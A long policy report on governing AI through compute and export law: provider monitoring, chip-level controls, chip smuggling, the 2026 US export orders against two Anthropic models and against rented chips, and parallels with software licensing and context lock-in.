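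Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten AI model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had run most of these jobs themselves under controlled conditions. Even if the error rate stayed at 5 per cent in practice, a classifier checking 10,000 jobs that included ten frontier training runs would flag about 500 harmless jobs along with nine or ten real ones. Heim and colleagues would therefore examine only the few customers who have enough chips for a frontier run.

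A customer can try to stay below that scale by dividing a job among several accounts or providers. Criminals split bank deposits in the same way to avoid automatic reports. Detecting divided jobs would require providers to share customer information with one another, which raises privacy and competition problems.

A provider that hosts the model itself can filter and log prompts and answers. If a customer instead rents a bare machine and runs GLM-5.3 on it, the provider can see that the chips are busy but not whether the model is drafting letters or writing exploits.

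Confidential computing hides a model's weights from data-centre staff, but it also hides misuse. The chip can, however, produce a signed statement about the program it ran. A developer might use this statement to prove, without showing anyone the weights, that it had run a required safety test. Heim and colleagues caution that, when they wrote, nobody had fully validated such proofs in production.

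### Watching rented chips for misuse

Heim and colleagues focus mainly on a few developers training very large models. Goemans and colleagues ask whether providers could also detect people who misuse finished models, which is harder because misuse may need little computing power. They consider three approaches and have doubts about all of them.

The simplest approach is for providers to check who their customers are. These know-your-customer checks would help investigators find the person behind an account and might deter some people from opening one. Critics have argued that the checks conflict with other rules, particularly privacy rules. Providers also can't learn what customers are doing just by knowing who they are.

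Providers could also monitor content. On a hosted model, an automated system could examine a targeted group of users and keep records only when it was very confident it had found something like pathogen development. Monitoring rented machines or highly confidential work might require advances in confidential computing. Even then, Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

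The remaining option is to look for unusual patterns of use, such as a sudden burst of inference. This could work for a task that is easy to misuse and benefits greatly from extra computation, such as searching code for security flaws. But the burst has to be large enough to stand out. A large provider would hardly notice AISI's attack simulations or the Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3, which cost at most about $1,000 each. This kind of monitoring looks more useful against an operation that runs thousands of agents for weeks.

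Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising when combined. If a classifier flagged dangerous content and usage jumped on the same account, the provider might have grounds to inspect a few specific records, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason for the work. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether the methods are commercially, technically and legally feasible.

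Customers could avoid any such scheme by renting elsewhere. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the one that coordinates rules on money laundering, and perhaps selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their providers. Renting abroad can also let a company use chips it isn't allowed to buy. A US rule on remote access addressed this gap in November 2026.

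### Controls built into the chip

A control built into the chip would keep working after the chip changed owners, even if the new owner didn't use a supervised provider. Sastry and colleagues describe several designs. One would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a limited set of approved partners, so that a buyer could use small groups of chips but couldn't combine thousands to train a frontier model. Another would make the chip slow down or stop when its digital licence expired, until a regulator renewed the licence. A third would allow a very large training run to start only if several parties had signed their approval, like the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person to open.

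Proposals to control AI through its chips, such as building in an off switch, were described as highly speculative in 2024. A hacker or hostile government that learned to operate an off switch could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI developers. A design that needs new hardware would not cover chips already sold.

Location verification is more modest and closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it needs trusted servers close enough to the chip to distinguish between neighbouring countries.

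Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install. A data-centre operator could use it to track its own chips, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed making location verification compulsory for export-controlled chips.

Even a compulsory system would only report that a chip was in the wrong place, and someone would still have to find it or cut off its support. Built-in kill switches would go further, but Nvidia has publicly opposed them and regards them as security flaws. It also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid hardware they think another government can switch off. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown risks in its H20 chip.

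### Smuggled chips and private machines

Chips are easier to track than files, but people still smuggle them. The Center for a New American Security, a US research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone can see of the trade. If all 140,000 were H100s in a single cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes them much less useful for training but still adequate for running finished models.

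Prosecutions give firmer evidence about smuggling methods, though they cover only the people who got caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. A working location check might catch relabeled chips that a registry based on paperwork could miss.

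Refusing chips to a country can also make AI harder to control through chips in the long run. Sastry and colleagues warn that buyers who can't get the best chips will use larger numbers of weaker ones, and will have a stronger reason to build their own supply chain. If they succeed, chip supply will be less concentrated, which will make chips harder to govern.

Most people who want to misuse a model don't need smuggled hardware. Even an order of chips big enough to run Kimi K3 would be too small to attract attention under rules designed for frontier training, and much smaller models run on gaming graphics cards. Estimating how much of the world's inference now happens outside the large providers is hard, because people who run models on their own machines usually have no reason to report it.

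Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer hardware unregulated because controlling it would intrude on almost everyone. They accept that this hardware will become capable of more dangerous work, and they propose using the largest clusters to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before a model on a personal computer can exploit them.

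## What happened when US export law was applied at different points

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export law to model weights, then to a hosted model, and then to rented chips. Export law mainly covers things that cross a border. A weights file can cross a border in hours, but someone abroad can also use a model or a chip that never moves. The department therefore had to decide each time what, if anything, was leaving the country.

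The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through its Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence to send an item abroad, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The regulations generally don't cover software or technology that its owner has already published for everyone.

### The control on closed weights

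The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips. It created a worldwide licence requirement for them and sorted countries into tiers. It also created a new export category, 4E091, for model weights.

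This category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An American developer would have needed a licence to copy such a model to many foreign data centres, even to serve its own customers there. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also extended its authority to controlled weights anywhere in the world, partly through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to items made abroad with US technology. A foreign developer that trained a closed model above that threshold on US-designed chips could therefore have needed a US licence too.

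BIS exempted published weights. It also left use over a network largely unregulated, because a person in Beijing who queries a model in Virginia never receives the weights. A licence requirement doesn't prevent theft either. The rule's security conditions for approved foreign data centres, due to start in January 2026, might have protected weights better than the licences did.

Nobody found out how well the rule worked, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told his enforcement staff not to apply it. Industry and US allies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though mostly, it seems, over chips. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts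 still applied. BIS removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

The weights control was therefore still part of the regulations in June 2026, but the department used a different power when it acted against two closed American models that month.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, without changing the rules for other companies.

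Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

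The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer in Seattle had opened Fable 5, Anthropic would have counted as exporting it to France. Her email address and payment card wouldn't have revealed her nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

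Business customers made the problem harder. A bank might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that sent every employee's questions through one account, so Anthropic saw only the bank. Greenberg Traurig warns that such indirect use could count too, including use through agents and other software that pass requests to a controlled model. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the nationality of everyone behind their accounts that evening. Instead, it cut everyone off, though its other models stayed available.

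An AI company could avoid a repeat by collecting passport details from all its users. But Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and most of them would have to hand over sensitive information just in case a government issued a similar order.

### The disputed grounds

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, because he could name a risk that export law recognises without giving evidence that these models posed it.

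Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's filters. This was the Amazon finding that Anthropic later judged minor. According to Steptoe, Axios had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials himself. The warning is harder to dismiss because Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud and stood to lose business if the government acted.

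Even if the bypass was serious, banning foreign nationals was an odd response, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. The bypass also had little to do with Mythos 5, which ran without the relevant filters. Export law allowed the department to act within hours, but only by restricting access for foreigners. The classifier that fixed the reported fault applied to every user.

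The order had supporters in both parties. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and said he agreed with the administration. Security specialists led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, called the use of deemed-export rules "just absurd".

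Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no company could release a new model, because every known safeguard has such weaknesses. That's a fair objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a short suspension while officials assess a report, because a company can restore access but can't take back a working exploit. But the department set no end date, and had apparently not established how serious the bypass was before it acted.

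### How the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed the risk that the model would be diverted to people who shouldn't have it. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department had effectively stopped treating nationality as decisive within those organisations.

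Lutnick's letter left out Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The version with fewer filters therefore came back first. That order makes sense if the concern is who has access rather than a weak filter, because officials can vet a list of organisations but not the public.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a freeze of roughly three weeks. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and most users were without the model for 19 days.

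In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. It also promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and provide computing power for their tests.

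Many safety researchers want early testing by outsiders, so the public may have gained from this. But no statute required these commitments, they don't bind any other developer, and the government obtained them while one of the company's main products was offline. Anthropic wants Congress to put such duties into law and apply them equally, which would be fairer and would also suit Anthropic, since it has already accepted them.

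### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can't freely buy the best US-designed chips, but they have often been able to rent them from data centres in other countries. In May 2025, when BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military or weapons use. The warning set no numerical limit, and it took another 18 months for a rule to set one.

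BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November 2026 and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day, and it took effect on 19 November. Lawyers' summaries differ in which of the three dates they use, but the deadlines run from 19 November.

Under section 744.24, the central provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or is about to provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in certain places. TPP is BIS's measure of chip power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the places as 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau.

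Suppose a data centre in Spain already rents a thousand Nvidia chips to a company in Singapore and orders more. If the Singaporean company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the supplier needs a licence. The supplier may also need one if the data centre's customer is a Spanish start-up that trains models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes an explanation from BIS that extends this to customers who provide finished models to such a company. Read literally, the explanation could cover a European developer with no Chinese owners and one Chinese client.

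Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, so suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking. A supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. BIS can push foreign data centres to carry out the know-your-customer checks that Heim and colleagues proposed, because data centres that don't may lose their supply of US chips.

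The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review (2026), a data centre that later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs authorisation, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a data centre that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

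BIS will consider these applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of refusal to most direct sales of advanced chips to China. It is therefore still easier to get approval to rent chips than to buy them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided they don't generate text, images or software.

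The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Moonshot allegedly accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand.

### What 750 chips can do

A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It therefore takes roughly 760 H100s to reach 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated a close figure of 750.

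Suppose a company trains a model on 750 H100s and uses 40 per cent of their capacity:

750 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 34 million seconds, or about 13 months

The company would take 13 months to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and almost 11 years to reach 10^26 operations, the level in the abandoned weights control. The obstacle is mostly time, because renting the chips for 13 months would cost only about $39 million at the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used. By then the leading developers would have released several better models.

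The same chips could train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* in less than a day, and the fine-tuning attack on those models needed only two chips for 17 hours. The limit therefore blocks a large pretraining run at one site but leaves a company more than enough computing power to modify an existing model.

The limit also leaves room to serve a model. Mozilla lists 64 chips for Kimi K3, so a company could run 11 copies within the limit, each answering many users at once, or 750 copies of a model that fits on a single chip. TPP is also an imperfect measure of serving capacity, because how fast a chip generates text often depends more on its memory than on its arithmetic.

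Dividing work between data centres to stay under the limit is easier for a company that serves a model than for one that trains it. The chips in a training run have to work together, and BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share work as a unified whole. But a single site can answer each user's question, so a company could rent just under the limit from several unrelated providers and send different users to each. BIS might argue that the sites were linked, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

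WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence. The limit may be low for a large data centre with Chinese customers, but it is far too high to affect individual misuse, which rarely needs hundreds of chips.

### Whether using a computer counts as an export

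BIS made the main legal argument against treating remote use as an export. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, it advised that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer who rents a chip receives the results of a calculation, but the chip does not move. WilmerHale describes the opinion as widely cited guidance.

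The same reasoning applies to a hosted model, because its users receive text, not the weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the June order stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover mere use of a model. Lutnick restricted all use by foreigners, including a student's request for help with an essay, so the order went beyond answers that the government could argue are themselves sensitive technology, such as detailed instructions for a weapon. Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the order, which left open whether those laws cover use of a model.

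BIS has partly solved this problem for rented chips by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, which are certainly exportable goods, and basing its decision on what the data centre will do with them. This approach seems reasonably secure legally for new shipments. It is shakier for chips already abroad, because BIS has to call a new rental contract an "in-country transfer" even though the chips stay in the same building with the same owner.

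The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit authority over remote use. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when BIS issued its rule. A company that challenges the rule in court will probably cite both BIS's support for the bill and BIS's old opinion.

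BIS also reinterpreted an older rule that restricts exporting chips "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says the rule has always applied when such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, suppliers who relied on a narrower interpretation may have broken the law, and BIS advises those in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

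### The limits on sanctioning a free file

These measures do little to control open-weight models from other countries. Export law restricts what leaves the United States, and an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it. If an American company publishes its model's weights, they are generally exempt as published material. US export law therefore has the least power over models that anyone can copy and the most over closed models, whose developers already monitor their users.

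Sanctions work differently, because they forbid Americans to deal with a named person or company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July 2026, after the government alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Sanctions could cut Moonshot off from American customers, banks and cloud providers. They could also affect Kimi K3 through its licence, which requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. A large American host couldn't lawfully do that if Moonshot were fully sanctioned.

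However, someone who already has the file needs no further dealings with Moonshot. The president also can't use the main US sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and courts haven't settled whether model weights qualify.

A 2024 case about Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, suggests another difficulty. A federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the parts of the program that nobody could change or control, because they weren't anyone's property. Model weights are different because their developer attaches a licence and may claim to own them. But Moonshot has no more power than anyone else to stop people from running the copies they have.

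Sanctions would also impose costs on the many American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions might deter a Chinese company that depends on American customers from publishing its next model, but they would be less likely to deter one that expects little American revenue or can count on its government's support.

### Speed, cost and due process

| | Closed weights, January 2025 | Hosted models, June 2026 | Rented chips, November 2026 |
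|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four months to comply, then no enforcement | Same evening | Four days from announcement, with 90 days for existing arrangements |
| Directly affected | Exporters of very large closed models | One company and all users of two models | Chip suppliers and data centres worldwide |
| Main cost to others | Preparing for a rule that never applied | 19 days without Fable 5 for most users | Customer checks, licences and lost business |
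| Chance to object | Four months of public comment | None beforehand | 60 days of comment after the rule took effect |

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of the weights and could switch off every use of them. The same order sent to a company that had already published its weights would have achieved almost nothing. But that central control also meant the order harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Axios reports that the sudden loss of access weakened the cyber defences of US allies, who are presumably among those the government would most want to have such a model.

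The chip rule's burdens are more gradual and fall on many more companies. Katten advises data centres to track how much computing power each group of customers uses, prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers. It also advises lenders to examine export risks before financing a data centre. Section 744.24 does not exempt data centres run by American companies. The rule also affects chip designers in countries such as Israel, because BIS used it to tighten controls on the factories that make their chips.

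Some of this work could make computing power easier to govern elsewhere. The Vanguard USA reports that, shortly before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But a data centre that finds the American requirements too burdensome has a reason to buy chips from other countries, if it can find good ones.

The June order gave the people affected the least protection. Anthropic had no hearing and no published standard for testing the claim about its filters. Kessler later told Congress that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and weren't required to, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have shown sooner that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical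 facts.

Some uncertainty remained after Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June, because he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Other developers could not tell what kind of fault would lead to a similar letter. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent while the models were still offline, had warned that the order raised important questions for the whole US industry.

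BIS gave companies more notice of the chip rule and published its reasoning, but it still put the rule into effect before receiving public comments. It also gave itself the power to send is-informed letters under section 744.24, so a chip supplier could learn that it needs a licence as abruptly as Anthropic did.

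## The software precedent: value moving from code to services that manage data

US export law can control models that a company runs for its customers much more effectively than model files that anyone can copy. Software licences had a similar problem in the early 2000s, when many of the most important programs became services that people used over the internet instead of installing. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly described that change at the time and now expects AI to follow the same path. If he is right, a government that concentrates on weights is restricting something that will soon be cheap and easy to replace.

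### From Linux to Google

*The Open Source Paradigm Shift* (O'Reilly, 2004) starts with a mistake by IBM. In 1981 IBM built its personal computer from standard parts and let other manufacturers copy the design. It licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, which kept the right to sell it to those manufacturers. Computers soon became a commodity, so buyers could swap one maker's product for another's, and Microsoft became more important than IBM. O'Reilly thought open-source programmers, who let anyone read, change and share their code, were about to make software a commodity too.

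He used to ask audiences of computer professionals who used Linux, and between 20 and 80 per cent raised their hands. When he asked who used Google, everyone did. Google ran on about 100,000 Linux servers, so they were all using Linux without thinking of it, and any rival to Google could have used the same operating system for free.

O'Reilly argued that Google's advantage lay largely in its data. If Google had published all its source code, a competitor would still have needed to copy the entire web and keep the copy up to date. Domain names are an even clearer case. BIND, the program that looks them up, was free, and its maintainer relied on donations and consulting fees. Network Solutions, which kept the register of names that BIND used, built a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

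O'Reilly's *What Is Web 2.0* (2005) contrasts Google with Netscape, which hoped to use its popular web browser to sell expensive server software. Browsers and servers both became commodities. Google sold no software, and O'Reilly wrote that the value of software like Google's is "proportional to the scale and dynamism of the data it helps to manage".

Running a service did not protect a company whose competitors could license the same data. MapQuest pioneered online maps in 1995 using licensed map data, and Yahoo, Microsoft and Google later entered the market by licensing the same data. O'Reilly reports that NavTeq, one of the suppliers, had spent $750 million on its database. Amazon also began with a book catalogue that its competitors could license, but it added material from publishers and customers until its catalogue was better than theirs. When O'Reilly looked up one of his company's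 programming books, he found 192 reviews on Amazon and 18 on Barnes & Noble.

### Why profits move

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave a more general explanation in a March 2004 talk that O'Reilly attended. Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) is a transcript of the talk.

Christensen argued that while a product isn't yet good enough for its customers, a company that designs the whole product has an advantage, because it can adjust every part to suit the others. In the early years of computing, for example, IBM had 70 per cent of the market and 95 per cent of the profits. Once the product is better than most customers need, they stop paying extra for improvements and care more about getting exactly what they want quickly. Manufacturers then switch to standard parts that fit together in a fixed way. Anyone can assemble those parts, so assembly earns little, and the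 profits go to whoever makes the parts that still limit performance. In personal computers, those parts were Intel's processors and Microsoft's operating system.

He called a version of this the law of conservation of attractive profits. When profits disappear at one stage of production because the product has become a commodity, an opportunity to earn them usually appears at an adjacent stage. Linux fitted the pattern because Google could alter it freely to suit its search engine, the part customers still wanted to see improved.

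Christensen's law about profits is best treated as a rule of thumb. It is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because "adjacent" could mean the layer above, the layer below or a component inside. Christensen and O'Reilly disagreed during the talk about why Red Hat, a company that sold Linux, made money. Christensen correctly predicted that Linux would spread through handheld devices, and most phones now run Android, which is built on Linux. But he also expected phones to become assemblies of standard parts, with the profits moving elsewhere. Three years later Apple launched the iPhone, designed its hardware and operating system together, and earned enormous profits from it. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports that academics had seldom tested even Christensen's better-known theory, about how cheap products defeat established companies.

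### Licences that couldn't follow the code

Free-software programmers tried to keep code open through its licence. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone may change a program, but anyone who distributes the changed version has to share its source code on the same terms. Companies such as Google and Amazon could change GPL programs and run them on their own servers without sharing the changes, because they didn't distribute them.

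Programmers called this the "ASP loophole", after "application service provider", an early name for such companies. According to Southern California Linux Expo's *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), Henry Poole of the company Affero asked the Free Software Foundation in 2002 to close the loophole in the GPL, which the foundation maintains. The same account says it wasn't really a loophole, because hosted programs weren't an issue when the foundation wrote the previous version of the GPL in 1991.

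The foundation considered a fix while revising the GPL. One draft let programmers add a clause requiring services to offer their source code. Smith (2007), in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, explained that the clause worked but was inelegant. The final version, released in June 2007, left the loophole open, as RedMonk noted.

The foundation put the requirement in a separate licence, the Affero GPL. Its one extra rule, according to the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL*, is that someone who modifies a program and lets other people use it on a server must offer them the modified source code. This gives users access to the code but not the data. Amazon could have published all its software and still been the only company with its customers' reviews. The GNU Project also concedes that users can't control computing that somebody else's server does for them.

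By 2018, some of the loudest complaints came from companies that made databases and similar tools. They gave their software away and earned money from related products and services, but cloud companies could sell access to the same software. BigDATAwire (2024) describes licence changes by Redis Labs, MongoDB and Confluent in 2018. GitHub's *What’s up with these new not-open source licenses?* explains that these companies wanted to stop cloud providers from building services from their code.

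In October 2018 MongoDB replaced the Affero GPL with a stricter licence of its own, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), anyone who offers SSPL software as a service must publish the programs a user would need to run their own copy of the service. A host might have to disclose its private software, so it would often rather buy a commercial licence. MongoDB kept the SSPL, but in January 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepted MongoDB's commands and ran on Amazon's own software.

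Elastic, which makes a popular search program, adopted the SSPL and a second restrictive licence in 2021. Amazon took the last version released under the old licence and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Elastic added the Affero GPL as an option in 2024. *Open Source Licensing 2026* (Kim, 2026) treats this as the end of a four-year arc.

Redis went through something similar more quickly. It moved its main database to restrictive licences in March 2024, according to OpenSource Risk Experts. Within days, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, a separate version based on the last open release. Redis added the Affero GPL as a licence option in May 2025.

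It isn't clear that the stricter licences made money. RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) looked for an effect at companies that had changed their licences, but only a few were public, with accounts it could examine. Slashdot interpreted Elastic's return to the Affero GPL as a further sign that restrictive licences aren't necessarily more profitable.

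A new licence applies only to later versions, so a cloud company with enough programmers can continue developing the last open version. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem, because they can't change the terms on copies that people already hold. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 targets large hosts, as the SSPL does, and has the same weakness.

### Context as the new source of lock-in

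*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applies the older argument to AI. It argues that models are becoming commodities and that companies will compete over context instead. Context is the data about a user and their work, such as past conversations, files, code and preferences, that makes an AI system useful to them. The paper compares a model without context to a borrowed phone, which is powerful but lacks your contacts and messages.

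A service that collects context about its users can give better answers, which attract more use and so more context. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, can remember that a user has a child and use this in later replies. Google and Microsoft have put their assistants into the email and office programs where people already keep their work. A user who switches to a better model may lose months of context, much as an Amazon customer who switched to another bookshop would have lost access to Amazon's reviews.

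Moure and colleagues want to prevent this lock-in with open protocols, shared technical rules that any company can use. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Ten applications and twenty services might need 200 separate connections without a common protocol, but with one, each of the 30 only has to support the protocol. By August 2025, more than 5,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer such a connection, were available.

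Each service still decides what to share. Slack, a workplace messaging service, had restricted outside access to its data, and Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own assistant but didn't offer other developers the full profile. OpenAI didn't let other applications read ChatGPT's memories, even with the user's consent. Moure and colleagues would require large platforms and AI companies to share such data at the user's request. They would also require the platforms to let approved applications act for the user, for example by sending an email. Their precedent is an EU law that makes banks give licensed companies access to customers' accounts and payment functions.

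Open protocols don't guarantee competition. Email and the web both run on them, and Google came to dominate email and web browsers anyway.

In a 2026 essay, O'Reilly calls open weights "table stakes", the minimum needed to take part. He recalls that Netscape and Microsoft tried to control the web in the 1990s by building more and more features into their products. Apache, a free program that did one job and let anyone add to it, won among web servers. O'Reilly concludes that a market stays open when people can easily replace one part with another, whatever each part's licence. He therefore wants the model, harness and context to remain separate, and worries that developers are moving more behaviour into the weights.

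O'Reilly wrote or co-wrote the main texts on both the software history and its application to AI, so agreement between those texts isn't independent confirmation. He also has a business interest in open-source developers, who buy his books and attend his events.

Portable context would help competition but complicate safety. A user banned by one host could take their history to a less careful one, and more companies would hold sensitive records. An agent with permission to act can also do more damage when it goes wrong. Moure and colleagues recommend limiting each permission to particular tasks and times, though MCP made authorisation checks optional.

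The services that agents connect to could become a separate, useful control point. An email provider can refuse to let an agent send 10,000 messages, whichever model the agent uses and wherever that model runs. But the provider has no control over agents that never use its service.

### Whether models have become interchangeable

The argument about context assumes that customers can easily replace one model with another, which is true for some products. Moure and colleagues point to Cursor, a code editor, and Perplexity, a search service, which used models from several developers and let people choose between them. Cursor grew from no revenue to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months. Customers of OpenRouter, the marketplace for model requests, could switch models automatically according to price or features. Chinese models' share of use there grew rapidly, which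 would have been difficult if switching were expensive.

Prices, however, suggest that models are not interchangeable. AISI's long attack simulation cost about 70 times as much with Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and hardly anyone would pay the difference if the two were interchangeable. Closed providers also took nearly all the revenue from models on OpenRouter in mid-2025. OpenRouter is one of the easiest places to switch models, yet many customers there were still paying extra for particular ones. Much of the Chinese models' growth came later, so the split may have changed since.

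Some users of open models don't see them as interchangeable either. Drew Breunig told O'Reilly that he had started using GLM and Kimi because they followed instructions better in his own harness, not to save money.

Developers can also refuse to sell. In 2025 Anthropic temporarily cut off Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was about to buy, from direct access to Claude. The loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 affected many more businesses. Records of how many of them switched to another model during those 19 days, and how many came back, would be better evidence than market shares.

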